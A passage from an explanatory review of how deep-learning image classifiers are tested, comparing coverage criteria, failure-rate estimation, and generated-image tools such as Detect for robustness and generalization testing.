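Many tools that researchers describe as testing generalization also keep their changes small. Merabishvili and colleagues define generalization testing as a search for new, valid inputs that cross or expose decision boundaries. Yet their mixing method rejects any image whose structural similarity (SSIM) to its source is below 0.95, where identical images score 1. It then counts a failure when the classifier no longer gives the source's class. This is a robustness test, except that the source image is itself generated. The VAE searches by Maryam and colleagues are also robustness tests, because they start from real test images, look for slight changes and reuse the original label.

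Weissl and colleagues are inconsistent about how new the inputs should be. They describe generalization tests as departures from the training distribution, but also as new, valid and within the distribution. These two aims may require different generators.

Mimicry, like the benchmark's search program, discards any seed that the classifier initially misclassifies. A simpler test would be to keep all the generated seeds, have people label them, and measure the classifier's accuracy on the unaltered seeds.

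To avoid the shared gaps, a tester could train the generator on images outside the classifier's training set, such as digits from writers in another country. The generated digits might then include closed 4s. But the tester would first have to collect those writers' digits, and could then test the classifier on them directly.

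## How does a tester know when enough inputs have been tried?

A test generator can keep producing images indefinitely, so testers need a rule for stopping. Programmers who test ordinary software often use code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the networks they tested.

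Researchers have proposed coverage criteria, which measure how much of a network's internal behaviour or input space the tests have exercised. Testers can also use a random sample of real inputs to estimate how often the network fails in use.

### Counting active neurons

A neuron is a small computing unit that turns the outputs of earlier neurons into one number. Pei and colleagues call it activated if that number exceeds a threshold $t$, such as 0. The neuron coverage of a test set $T$, for a network with the set of neurons $N$, is

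$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

Their example network has eight neurons. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so the coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a second picture activated four neurons, two of them for the first time, the coverage would rise to 7/8, or 87.5%.

Their tool DeepXplore also uses neuron coverage to guide its search. It needs several networks trained for the same task and a seed that all of them assign to the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ and a neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet, then alters the image to increase

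$$\sum_{i \neq j} F_i(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_i(x)[c]$ is the confidence of network $i$ in class $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's output, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first two terms push network $j$ to disagree with the others, and the third pushes the neuron over its threshold. If the networks disagree about a class, at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to supply a label. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

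The coverage figure depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. In one CIFAR-10 network, ordinary test images activated 96% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 but only 0.16% at a threshold of 0.75. Coverage can also be high after too little testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and adds that corner-case behaviour can still appear after coverage reaches 100%.

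### Dividing up each neuron's range

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria. They run the training images through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. For k-multisection neuron coverage, they divide each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections $S_1^n, \ldots, S_k^n$ and compute the share of all sections that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n, x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

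Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and $k$ is 5, so the range is split into five equal sections. Test outputs of 1.2, 1.9 and 7 fall in two of the sections, so the neuron's coverage is 40%. An output of 11 would not increase coverage, because it lies outside the range. Ma and colleagues count such outputs separately, since failures may also occur there.

The table lists their criteria with results for LeNet-4, a small digit classifier. The last column shows the results after adding images from an attack that changes a few pixels of each test image to cause an error.

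| Criterion | What it counts | 10,000 test images | With 10,000 attack images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage ($k$ = 10,000) | Sections reached within the training range | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Regions reached above or below the training range | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons pushed above their training range | 13.5% | 27.7% |
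| Top-1 neuron coverage | Neurons that were the most active in their layer at least once | 62.2% | 66.2% |
| Top-1 neuron patterns | Different sequences of most active neurons, layer by layer | 787 | 1,395 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. But the larger set has twice as many images, and they didn't test how much another 10,000 ordinary digits would have added to coverage. Some of the criteria are also uninformative in large networks. On ImageNet, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns, so counting patterns was nearly the same as counting images.

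*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives another reason to doubt coverage criteria. Its preliminary experiments found images that fool the network throughout the finely divided space these criteria define, but natural images were very sparse there. Earlier tests with high coverage probably found failures because they were searching for them, rather than because their coverage was high.

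### Measuring surprise

Surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, compares a test input with the training data using activations, the outputs of a chosen layer of neurons, instead of pixels. One version estimates the density of training activations around the test input's activations and takes the negative logarithm, so an input in a sparse region gets a high score.

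Another version uses distances. Suppose the network assigns an input to class 5. Let $a$ be the distance from the input to the nearest training example of class 5, and $b$ the distance from that example to the nearest training example of any other class. The surprise is $a/b$. It is close to 0 when the input is almost identical to a training example of class 5, and above 1 when the input is farther from its nearest class 5 example than that example is from another class.

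To turn the scores into coverage, the tester sets an upper limit $U$, divides the range from 0 to $U$ into equal buckets, and computes the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. With a limit of 2 and ten buckets, inputs with surprise scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.58 all fall into the third bucket, so they give a coverage of 10%. High coverage therefore requires inputs at many levels of surprise, including low ones.

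Surprise adequacy suits generalization testing better than counting activated neurons, because it measures how far the tests depart from the training data. However, it can't distinguish a readable digit in unfamiliar handwriting from an unreadable smear, since both may differ greatly from that data.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test sets with higher neuron coverage expose more errors. They added the goal of activating more neurons to two standard attack methods, then generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They compared coverage with the share of images the network got wrong in 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Only two combinations showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. In a similar comparison with automatic measures of naturalness, 44 of 64 results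 linked higher coverage to less natural images.

In this experiment, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the researchers gave more weight to activating neurons. The study is therefore good evidence that neuron coverage is a poor target for a search. It doesn't show whether, given two ordinary test sets of the same size, the one with higher coverage would expose more failures.

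Invalid inputs can also raise coverage. Dola and colleagues measured the coverage of images that their validator had classed as valid or invalid. In a digit network with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons (69%). Adding 100 invalid images raised the total to 42 (81%). A tester aiming for 80% coverage would have reached it only after adding the invalid images.

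Dola and colleagues compared valid and invalid images across eight networks, three test generators and four criteria. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones. One generator produced no valid images, so its comparisons were almost certain to count toward that 72%. Without that generator, the share drops to about 59%. Their validator also rejects many images that people can read, and extra coverage from those may be useful.

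*TESTNAV* covers a different task, which is to find the 27 combinations of perturbations with the best trade-offs between lost accuracy and similarity to the seeds. Its own method found 99.3% of them on average. The paper also evaluates searches guided only by a coverage, surprise or uncertainty measure. With SSIM as the similarity measure, k-multisection coverage found 90%, likelihood-based surprise 58%, and top-k neuron coverage 50%. With KID, k-multisection coverage also found 99.3%.

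The researchers conclude that coverage doesn't reliably identify the important failures. The tie at 99.3% is weak evidence against this because the budget allowed 6,480 proposals for only 1,296 combinations, so a random search that never repeated itself would have found all 27. Top-k neuron coverage did worse than that, which means it steered the search away from half of the combinations it was supposed to find.

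*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey of 89 papers, lists the correlation between structural coverage and testing objectives as an open challenge. Much of this research assumes that tests that exercise more of a network's behaviour are more likely to reveal errors. The survey also describes a more modest use for coverage, choosing which inputs in a large unlabelled collection people should label first.

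### A criterion for whole layers

One reply to these criticisms is that the early criteria were too crude. They treat neurons as independent and cut continuous outputs into sections. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how they vary together. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, it averages the absolute covariances over all pairs of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. It then adds up the layers:

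$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

NLC needs no threshold and did better than earlier criteria in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it doesn't behave like a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10, NLC is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

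Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring tests that would lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the value rises from 25 to 62.5, but if +10 and −10 come first, it stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell how close a value of 100 is to complete coverage.

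Kim and colleagues also object to how Yuan and colleagues evaluated the criterion. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage, then checked which criteria gave that result. If coverage and diversity are different, a criterion can fail this check without being wrong. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, helped devise the rival surprise criteria, but the example with four tests is simple enough for anyone to verify. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could guide a test generator, which only has to identify the more promising of two inputs.

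### Seven criteria in the same search

The most recent large comparison is *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), which studies fuzzing. A fuzzer repeatedly alters seed images, reports any altered image that the network misclassifies, and keeps the others as new seeds if they increase coverage. The researchers combined seven criteria with three rules for choosing the next seed and ran each combination on four datasets, for 84 setups.

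The choice of criterion had little effect on the coverage the search reached but a large effect on how long it took. Fuzzing took more than two days on average with k-multisection coverage, about 19 hours with neuron coverage, and about two hours with class dispersion, which measures how far the activations of test images lie from their class average.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the failures found by the search guided by class dispersion had a k-multisection coverage of 79.8%, compared with 75.8% for the search guided by k-multisection coverage. If aiming at a criterion doesn't raise it more than aiming at something else, the guidance may be contributing very little. The study compares the criteria only with one another, so it doesn't show how well fuzzing would work without coverage guidance.

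The rule for choosing seeds mattered more. TensorFuzz, which concentrates on recently altered images, found failures from only 7% of the seeds. Vekariya and colleagues' rule, which limits how many times the program can alter each seed, found failures from 78%. On CIFAR-100, they retrained the network on failures from each method and tested it on other failures from the fuzzing runs. Its accuracy rose by about 24 points with TensorFuzz and 84 with their rule. This is a result about robustness, because the failures used for testing are also altered copies of the same test images, although they call it a gain in "generalization robustness".

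Each run stopped after 15,000 rounds because coverage had levelled off by then. A tester could use this levelling-off as a stopping rule, but it shows only that the program's brightness changes, blurs and other alterations had stopped producing new activations, and new handwriting might still produce many.

Class dispersion has two of the flaws that Kim and colleagues found in NLC. It is an average, so adding an ordinary image can lower it, and it has no upper limit. Surprise coverage has an upper limit, but a test set made up entirely of failures can score lower on it than an ordinary test set. On house numbers, the ordinary test images filled 86% of the distance-based buckets, while the failures from each search filled between 48% and 61%, presumably because they clustered at similar levels of surprise.

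### Covering kinds of input

For generalization testing, the range of valid inputs tried is a better measure than the neurons they activate. DeepHyperion, a tool introduced by Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues in 2021, measures this range with a map of input features. For handwritten digits, one axis could be stroke thickness and the other slant. The tool places each generated digit in the matching cell, and in each cell it keeps the digit on which the network comes closest to failing or fails most clearly. It then alters the kept digits to fill more cells and find worse cases.

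Suppose the map has ten levels of thickness and ten of slant, and the tests fill 60 of the 100 cells. If the network fails mainly in the cells for thin, strongly slanted digits, the developer learns what kind of digit to collect next. Some cells may stay empty because no readable digit fits them, so 100% coverage isn't always possible. The map also covers only the features that somebody chose, so a tester could fill every cell without including a 7 with a bar through its stem.

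A generative model can supply the features instead. Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, a criterion that measures how many combinations of a variational autoencoder's latent values the test images include. In 2024, Dola and colleagues presented CIT4DNN, which uses such combinations to generate diverse and rare inputs.

Testers can rarely cover every combination of latent values. With eight values, each divided into five ranges, there are $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations. Combinatorial testing therefore covers only the combinations within small groups of values, such as all pairs. Eight values form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of ranges, for a total of 700. One image covers 28 of these, so a tester needs at least 25 images, and in practice somewhat more. Groups of three have 7,000 combinations in total, which require at least 125 images.

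Such a criterion has a known maximum, never falls when a tester adds images, and doesn't depend on their order. It doesn't depend on the network under test either, so a tester can reuse one set of images for several networks. But like other generative models, the autoencoder is unlikely to represent styles missing from its training images, so a test set with full coverage may still lack those styles.

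### Estimating how often the network fails

No coverage criterion gives the probability that the network will fail on its next input. To estimate that, the tester draws inputs at random from real use, obtains the right answers and counts the errors. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the draws are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

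$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 draws and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, 3,000 draws would all give correct answers at most about 5% of the time. A tester can therefore decide when to stop by choosing an acceptable failure rate and calculating how many draws are needed to support it. A limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 draws without a failure, and 0.001% takes about 300,000. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,740 draws instead of 3,000 to support the 0.1% limit.

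Every input drawn for the test needs a correct label. If labellers get 0.5% of the images wrong, even a perfect network will appear to fail about 15 times in 3,000. The draws also have to be independent, and 3,000 consecutive frames from one car's camera may show only a few dozen different scenes. If developers repair the network after a failure, they need fresh draws, because they may have tuned the new version to the old ones.

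The limit applies to the mixture of inputs in the sample. If one road image in 1,000 shows snow, a sample of 3,000 contains about three snowy images. Three correct answers show only that the failure rate in snow is below 63%, with the same confidence. A manufacturer who cares about snow has to sample snowy images separately. The limit also no longer holds if the mixture changes, for example when the cars go on sale in a colder country.

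### Failures found by search

The digit network in Vekariya and colleagues' study classified 98.98% of MNIST's test images correctly. Its accuracy was 2.66% on the 163,327 failures that fuzzing produced, but low accuracy was guaranteed there because the researchers kept those images for having been misclassified by the network.

Counting all the images a search tries, including those the network gets right, doesn't solve the problem. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the network fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. If $p(x)$ is the probability of meeting $x$ in use and $q(x)$ the probability that the search tries it, then

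$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_x p(x) f(x), \qquad \text{failure rate in the search} = \sum_x q(x) f(x)$$

Suppose 1% of the digits a network reads in use are smudged. The network misreads 20% of smudged digits and 0.1% of clean ones, so its failure rate in use is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. If 90% of the digits tried in a search are smudged, the measured failure rate for the same network will be about 18%.

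A tester who had drawn at random within each group could correct for this, because the share of smudged digits is known for both the search and real use. Test generators instead choose alterations that lower the network's confidence, and some of the resulting images would never occur in use. Nobody knows $p(x)$ or $q(x)$ for an image made this way, so a tester cannot weight it.

A search that finds nothing doesn't provide an upper limit either, since a different search might have found a failure. But one valid failure with a correct label proves that the network can fail in that way, and the developer can investigate it even if such inputs are too rare to appear in 3,000 random draws.

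## Can one input test both robustness and generalization?

One input can test both robustness and generalization if it keeps its seed's label and is a plausible example that the network has never seen. Suppose a tester uses an image generator to create a new face with glasses, then thickens the eyebrows. The label "glasses" still applies, so the altered picture tests robustness. The face is also in no photo collection, so the picture tests generalization too. If the tester removes the glasses instead, the label no longer applies, and the picture can test only generalization.

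Detect, a tool by Chen and colleagues, produces tests for both robustness and generalization from the same generated faces. It changes one feature at a time and chooses the oracle based on whether that feature is relevant to the task. A feature is relevant if changing it alone can change the correct label. Relevance depends only on the task, but whether an irrelevant feature is spurious also depends on the network. For example, eyebrows are irrelevant to every glasses classifier but spurious only for those whose scores shift when the eyebrows change.

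### From one face to two kinds of test

The glasses classifier returns a single score, or logit, which is positive for "glasses" and negative for "no glasses". Detect tests it in five steps:

1. It generates a face with StyleGAN. This generator turns random numbers into 9,088 style channels, each of which controls some aspect of the picture, and then draws the picture from them.
2. It estimates how strongly each channel affects the classifier's logit by computing gradients for ten slightly noisy copies of the channel values and averaging them. It keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer of the generator and the top five in each fine layer.
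3. It changes one of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that moves the logit towards zero, and draws the face again. If the logit changes by more than 40%, the channel counts as influential.
4. It asks a vision-language model whether glasses have appeared or disappeared, and takes a majority vote over several faces altered through the same channel.
5. If the vote is no, it records the channel as spurious and keeps the original label. If the vote is yes, it searches for the smallest change to the channel that reverses the classifier's answer, and the vision-language model labels the resulting image afresh.

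With the gradients, screening takes about six seconds per face, compared with 140 seconds for a version that tries all 9,088 channels one by one.

The two outcomes in step 5 need different oracles because a changed answer can be right or wrong depending on what else changed.

| Change to a face with glasses | Classifier's response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker eyebrows | "Glasses", with nearly the same logit | Pass |
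| Thicker eyebrows | "Glasses", with half the logit | Robustness failure by Detect's rule |
| Thicker eyebrows | "No glasses" | Robustness failure |
| Glasses disappear | "No glasses" | Correct |
| Glasses get thinner but stay visible | "No glasses" | Generalization failure |
| Glasses disappear | "Glasses" | Generalization failure |

Detect's search misses failures like the one in the last row. It follows up only channels that shift the logit, and it records a boundary image only if the classifier's answer changes. If glasses disappear from a face and the classifier's answer stays the same, Detect records no image. A tester could find such failures by having the vision-language model label every altered face, including those that didn't change the classifier's answer.

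### Two accurate classifiers compared

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that detect glasses, both trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One was a ResNet-50 with all its layers trained. The other was SWAG, a vision transformer with only its last two layers trained, which they chose for its reported resistance to spurious features. On ordinary test photographs, the ResNet-50 was 99.70% accurate and SWAG was 99.17% accurate.

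Starting from 88 generated faces, they counted the channels that were influential in more than one altered image. ResNet-50 had 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels, and SWAG had 39 and 56. The share of relevant channels is therefore

$$\frac{68}{68 + 36} = 0.65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{39}{39 + 56} = 0.41$$

By this measure, SWAG relies more than ResNet-50 on features unrelated to glasses, although their accuracies differ by only half a percentage point. SWAG reacted to spurious features such as face width, lighting and exposure, while ResNet-50 reacted to eyebrow height, clothing and frame style.

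However, the channel counts are inconsistent. The study lists only 94 channels for ResNet-50 and 60 for SWAG, but the relevant and spurious channels total 104 and 95, respectively. At least 10 and 35 channels must therefore appear in both groups, although the definitions don't allow overlap. Presumably these channels altered the glasses on some faces but not on others. The size of the gap between the two networks depends on how one counts the overlapping channels.

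| Way of counting | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant channels, out of relevant plus spurious | 68/104 = 65% | 39/95 = 41% |
| Relevant channels, out of all channels listed | 68/94 = 72% | 39/60 = 65% |
| Altered images in which the change was relevant | 329/415 = 79% | 55/168 = 33% |

ResNet-50 is ahead each time, but its lead ranges from 7 to 47 points. The second row follows the study's written definition of the ratio, which divides by all influential features. Keeping only the channels that were influential more than once removes 60% of ResNet-50's influential channels and 87% of SWAG's.

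Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG did worse because most of its layers never adapted to the task. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design and earlier training, so one comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Repairing the classifier

The researchers then tried to repair ResNet-50 by retraining its last layer on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated faces. They held back a fifth of the images relabelled by the vision-language model for testing. Accuracy on these images rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7%.

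The search selected boundary images because the classifier's answer changed, yet the unrepaired classifier already agreed with 93.5% of the new labels. In most cases, then, the answer changed because the glasses had appeared or disappeared, and the classifier was right. A tester who reused the original labels would have reported all those correct answers as failures.

The perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence. The researchers split the images at random, so versions of the same face could be in both the training and test sets. The same vision-language model labeled both sets, so the classifier may have learned some of that model's mistakes. The test covers only relevant features, and the researchers report no comparable figure for the spurious ones. The repair may therefore have improved generalization near the decision boundary without making the classifier less sensitive to eyebrows.

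### When one channel changes several features

Detect's sorting requires each channel to control a single feature. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is imperfect, and justify their choice of style channels with a disentanglement score of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for an earlier stage of StyleGAN. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) reported both scores in *StyleSpace Analysis*. They generated half a million faces, labeled their attributes with classifiers, and trained a model to predict the attributes from the generator's internal values. A score of 1 means that each value carries information about at most one attribute. On another set of faces, the style channels scored 0.63, so 0.75 isn't a fixed property of the generator.

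Wu and colleagues also found single channels that cleanly controlled one attribute for 16 of 26 attributes, including glasses, but not for others such as youth or chubbiness. Even for the glasses channels, they list gender, wrinkles and beards as related attributes. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) gives a clearer example from the earlier stage of StyleGAN, where the direction that makes a face older also adds glasses. A tester who used that direction to check robustness to age would change the correct answer.

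If a change clearly affects the glasses and slightly affects something else, Detect conservatively counts the feature as relevant. This avoids reusing a label that may be wrong, but the classifier may have responded to the side effect. For example, if the eyebrows move whenever the glasses fade, the test can't show which of the two lowered the logit.

The majority vote is less cautious. If a channel removes the glasses from one face in five, it is relevant by definition, but the vote classifies it as irrelevant, so the face that lost its glasses keeps a label that is now wrong.

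*SeFaR* avoids the vote by having experts list the irrelevant features in advance, then uses an image-editing model to vary them. One test reuses Mozumder and colleagues' rule against accelerating when a vehicle is close ahead. The vehicle's colour shouldn't matter, but the network broke the rule in 39.7% of tests with a green vehicle and 11.3% of those with a blue one. Such a test is ill-defined if the listed feature is actually relevant. For example, if the rule is not to pass a stopped school bus, turning the bus into a saloon car removes the reason to wait.

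Across three datasets, automatic checkers found that 93.4% of the edited images still met the requirement's condition, and 16.3% of the tests failed. In the worst case, if every image that no longer met the condition also failed its test, about two-fifths of the failures would be false. The true share is probably lower, because the checkers make errors, and the researchers inspected some of the rejected images and judged that they still met the condition.

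### Mistakes by the labelling model

If the vision-language model misses a change to the glasses, Detect records a relevant channel as spurious and counts the classifier's reasonable response as a fault. Recent tests suggest that this risk is realistic for subtle changes. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on identifying the difference between two images, and their accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 89.6%. Every pair differed, but four models, including three small ones with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered "no difference" to between 48% and 81% of the questions about low-level changes. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) reports that current models struggle with this sort of comparison, while people succeed at it.

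Detect's question is easier than most of these. When glasses appear, the picture's content changes, a kind of change the same four models detected much more often, and Detect adds a mask showing where the images differ. But its model is small, at 8 billion parameters, and rims that fade slightly are closer to the changes that small models miss.

Having people check only the answers the model is unsure about may not help much. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models to judge whether robots had done their tasks correctly, and found that the models' stated uncertainty had little relation to whether they were right.

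Detect's relevance question also allows only two answers, that the glasses changed or that they didn't, so the model can't reject a distorted face. *VLTest* (2026), which tests models that take both pictures and text, gives its judge four options: the expected answer is preserved, it has changed, the input is invalid, or the judge abstains. The judge chooses without seeing the tested model's output, and a failure counts only if the expected answer is preserved.

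### The 40% threshold

Chen and colleagues chose the 40% threshold to catch large shifts while ignoring small fluctuations. A glasses answer reverses only when the logit shifts by more than 100%, because it has to cross zero. Detect therefore reports every shift that reverses an answer, and many that leave the answer correct. If thicker eyebrows lower a logit from 5 to 2.5, a 50% shift, Detect counts the eyebrows as spurious even though the classifier's probability for glasses falls only from 99.3% to 92.4%.

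This is reasonable as an early warning, since a second small change might reverse the answer. But a spurious channel doesn't necessarily cause an error, and the share of relevant channels can depend heavily on the threshold. If a network has ten relevant channels that each shift the logit by 80% and ten irrelevant ones that each shift it by 45%, its share of relevant channels is 50% with a threshold of 40% and 100% with a threshold of 50%. Step size matters too, because a larger change to each channel pushes more of them over any threshold. Repeating the comparison of ResNet-50 and SWAG at several thresholds would show how much of the gap depends on the threshold chosen.

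Detect's boundary search has a clearer advantage. On the glasses task, Detect took about 1.3 seconds per test, compared with 97 seconds for Mimicry, and Detect's images were closer to both the original face and the decision boundary. For car detection, though, Mimicry's images were closer to the decision boundary.

### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

An older argument also connects the two goals, but it is based on the kind of image a search produces rather than the feature the search changes. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) starts from the idea of a data manifold, the small part of all possible images that a data source can produce. An image of a printed letter may have 784 pixels, but a handful of values determine it, such as the letter, font, size and angle. Changing the angle gives another image on the manifold, while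 adding specks to the background usually gives an image off it.

An adversarial example is an altered image that someone has designed to make the network fail. Ordinary attacks on pixels mostly leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that could come from the data source and satisfies

$$h(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

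The network's answer $h(\tilde{x})$ is wrong, and the seed's label $y$ is still the most probable one. They argue that the mistake is a generalization error because the data source could have produced this image without an attacker. The mistake is also a robustness failure because the image keeps its seed's label.

To find such images, they encode a seed as a latent vector $z$ and search for a small change $\zeta$ to it that raises the network's loss $J$ as much as possible:

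$$\max_{\lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le \eta} J(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta),\, y)$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder.

"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" introduces FONTS, a dataset with a known manifold, because the true manifold of most datasets is unknown. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random. The paper attacks the pixels of test images and then, for each attacked image, looks for the closest image the program could have produced. This was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image away from the manifold instead of along it.

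They then trained five networks at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the networks made fewer errors on ordinary test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed. The same pattern appeared for handwritten characters and, less clearly, for pictures of clothing. Training with on-manifold examples also reduced ordinary test error on FONTS, especially with few training images.

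This supports a close link, but the study's claim that "on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization" goes a little too far. More training data improved both results, but that doesn't prove they measure the same thing. A search also picks out the hardest images, however rare, so its success rate doesn't estimate the ordinary error rate. The manifold contains only what the original data source can produce, and digits by writers from a new country may lie outside it. The argument therefore covers generalization to more data of the same kind, but not to a new population.

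For real photographs, the method also relies on a learned generator. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class to keep the label the same, but one trained only on 5s can still draw something that people would read as a 6. They concede that their generated images don't always lie on the true manifold, and most of those for CelebA weren't very realistic. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives another reason to check labels. On small colour photographs, on-manifold attacks had to change the image much more than unrestricted ones did, and they added visible features of the target class, such as a bird's features to a plane.

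A tester who has run only pixel attacks still has to run on-manifold ones. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that adversarial training, the usual defence against pixel attacks, concentrates on off-manifold changes and neglects on-manifold ones. This may also be relevant to the supposed trade-off between robust and ordinary accuracy.

### Inputs with more than one right answer

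By the definition above, a digit that is 51% likely to be a 3 and 49% likely to be an 8 counts as a 3, so a network that answers "8" has made an error, even though nearly half of readers might call the image an 8. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) calls an input truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$. Whether an input is truly ambiguous depends on the image and the task, not on the network.

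A truly ambiguous input can't serve as an ordinary pass-or-fail test for either goal, because both need a single right answer. If half of all readers see a 3 and half see an 8, the result depends on which reader supplied the label. Taken literally, though, the definition of ambiguity is too broad, because it includes a neat 3 that one reader in a thousand would call an 8. A tester therefore needs a cut-off, such as requiring 90% of readers to agree.

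A network's uncertainty is a poor guide to which images are ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was least certain and judged only 18 to be ambiguous. Some of the others were unreadable, and some were clear digits that were difficult for the classifier.

To get more ambiguous images, they built a generator called AmbiGuess. It trains an autoencoder on just two classes, such as 3 and 8, and separates their latent vectors into two clusters. It generates images from points between the clusters, and another network estimates how probable each class is. For the test set, the researchers kept images whose two probabilities differed by at most 25 percentage points, so the most uneven split allowed was 62.5% to 37.5%.

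Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits ranked the labelled class first for only 53% of the ambiguous test images, but in the top two for 98%. For clothing, the figures were 51% and 94%. A pass-or-fail test would have counted nearly half of the images as errors, although the networks' top two answers were usually the right pair.

These figures don't show that people find the images ambiguous, because the networks had trained on 20,000 images from the same generator, with labels from the same source. Networks trained only on ordinary digits had the labelled class in their top two for 64% of the ambiguous digits. Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 images from each dataset and considered few of the digits bad, but they left a larger human study for later. They also note that real clothes are rarely ambiguous between most pairs of classes, so many of the clothing images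 are overlays of two garments.

Ambiguity is especially a problem for searches near the decision boundary. A good classifier's boundary should run through the ambiguous images, because either answer is acceptable for them. Clear images between the boundary and the ambiguous region are misclassified, and adding them to the training data should help. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which presents another generator that searches near the boundary, therefore treats a changed answer as something to investigate, not as a definite error. When Detect relabels its boundary images, the vision-language model may answer "Ambiguous" instead of "Yes" or "No". A tester can set those images aside and score the classifier on the rest.

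The ambiguous images are still useful for testing a supervisor, a program that flags inputs on which the network is likely to be wrong. Weiss and colleagues measured how often each of 16 supervisors rated a random problem image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. A supervisor that used the network's highest class probability scored 96% on ambiguous digits, but only 79% on pictures of clothing shown to the digit classifier. The distance-based surprise score scored 48% and 98%, respectively. It compares an input with the training data, which in this experiment included ambiguous digits, so the ambiguous test images did not stand out as unusual.

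## Does robustness to perturbed images predict accuracy on new ones?

Collecting new photographs costs far more than blurring or darkening an existing test set. If the networks that handle blur and noise best were also the best at recognizing new photographs, testers could skip much of the collecting. In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and concluded, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, that the two abilities were at most weakly related. Later studies found closer links for some kinds of new images. The question is harder to answer for models trained on pictures from across the web, because their training data already include much of what made the older test sets unfamiliar.

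### Three kinds of natural shift

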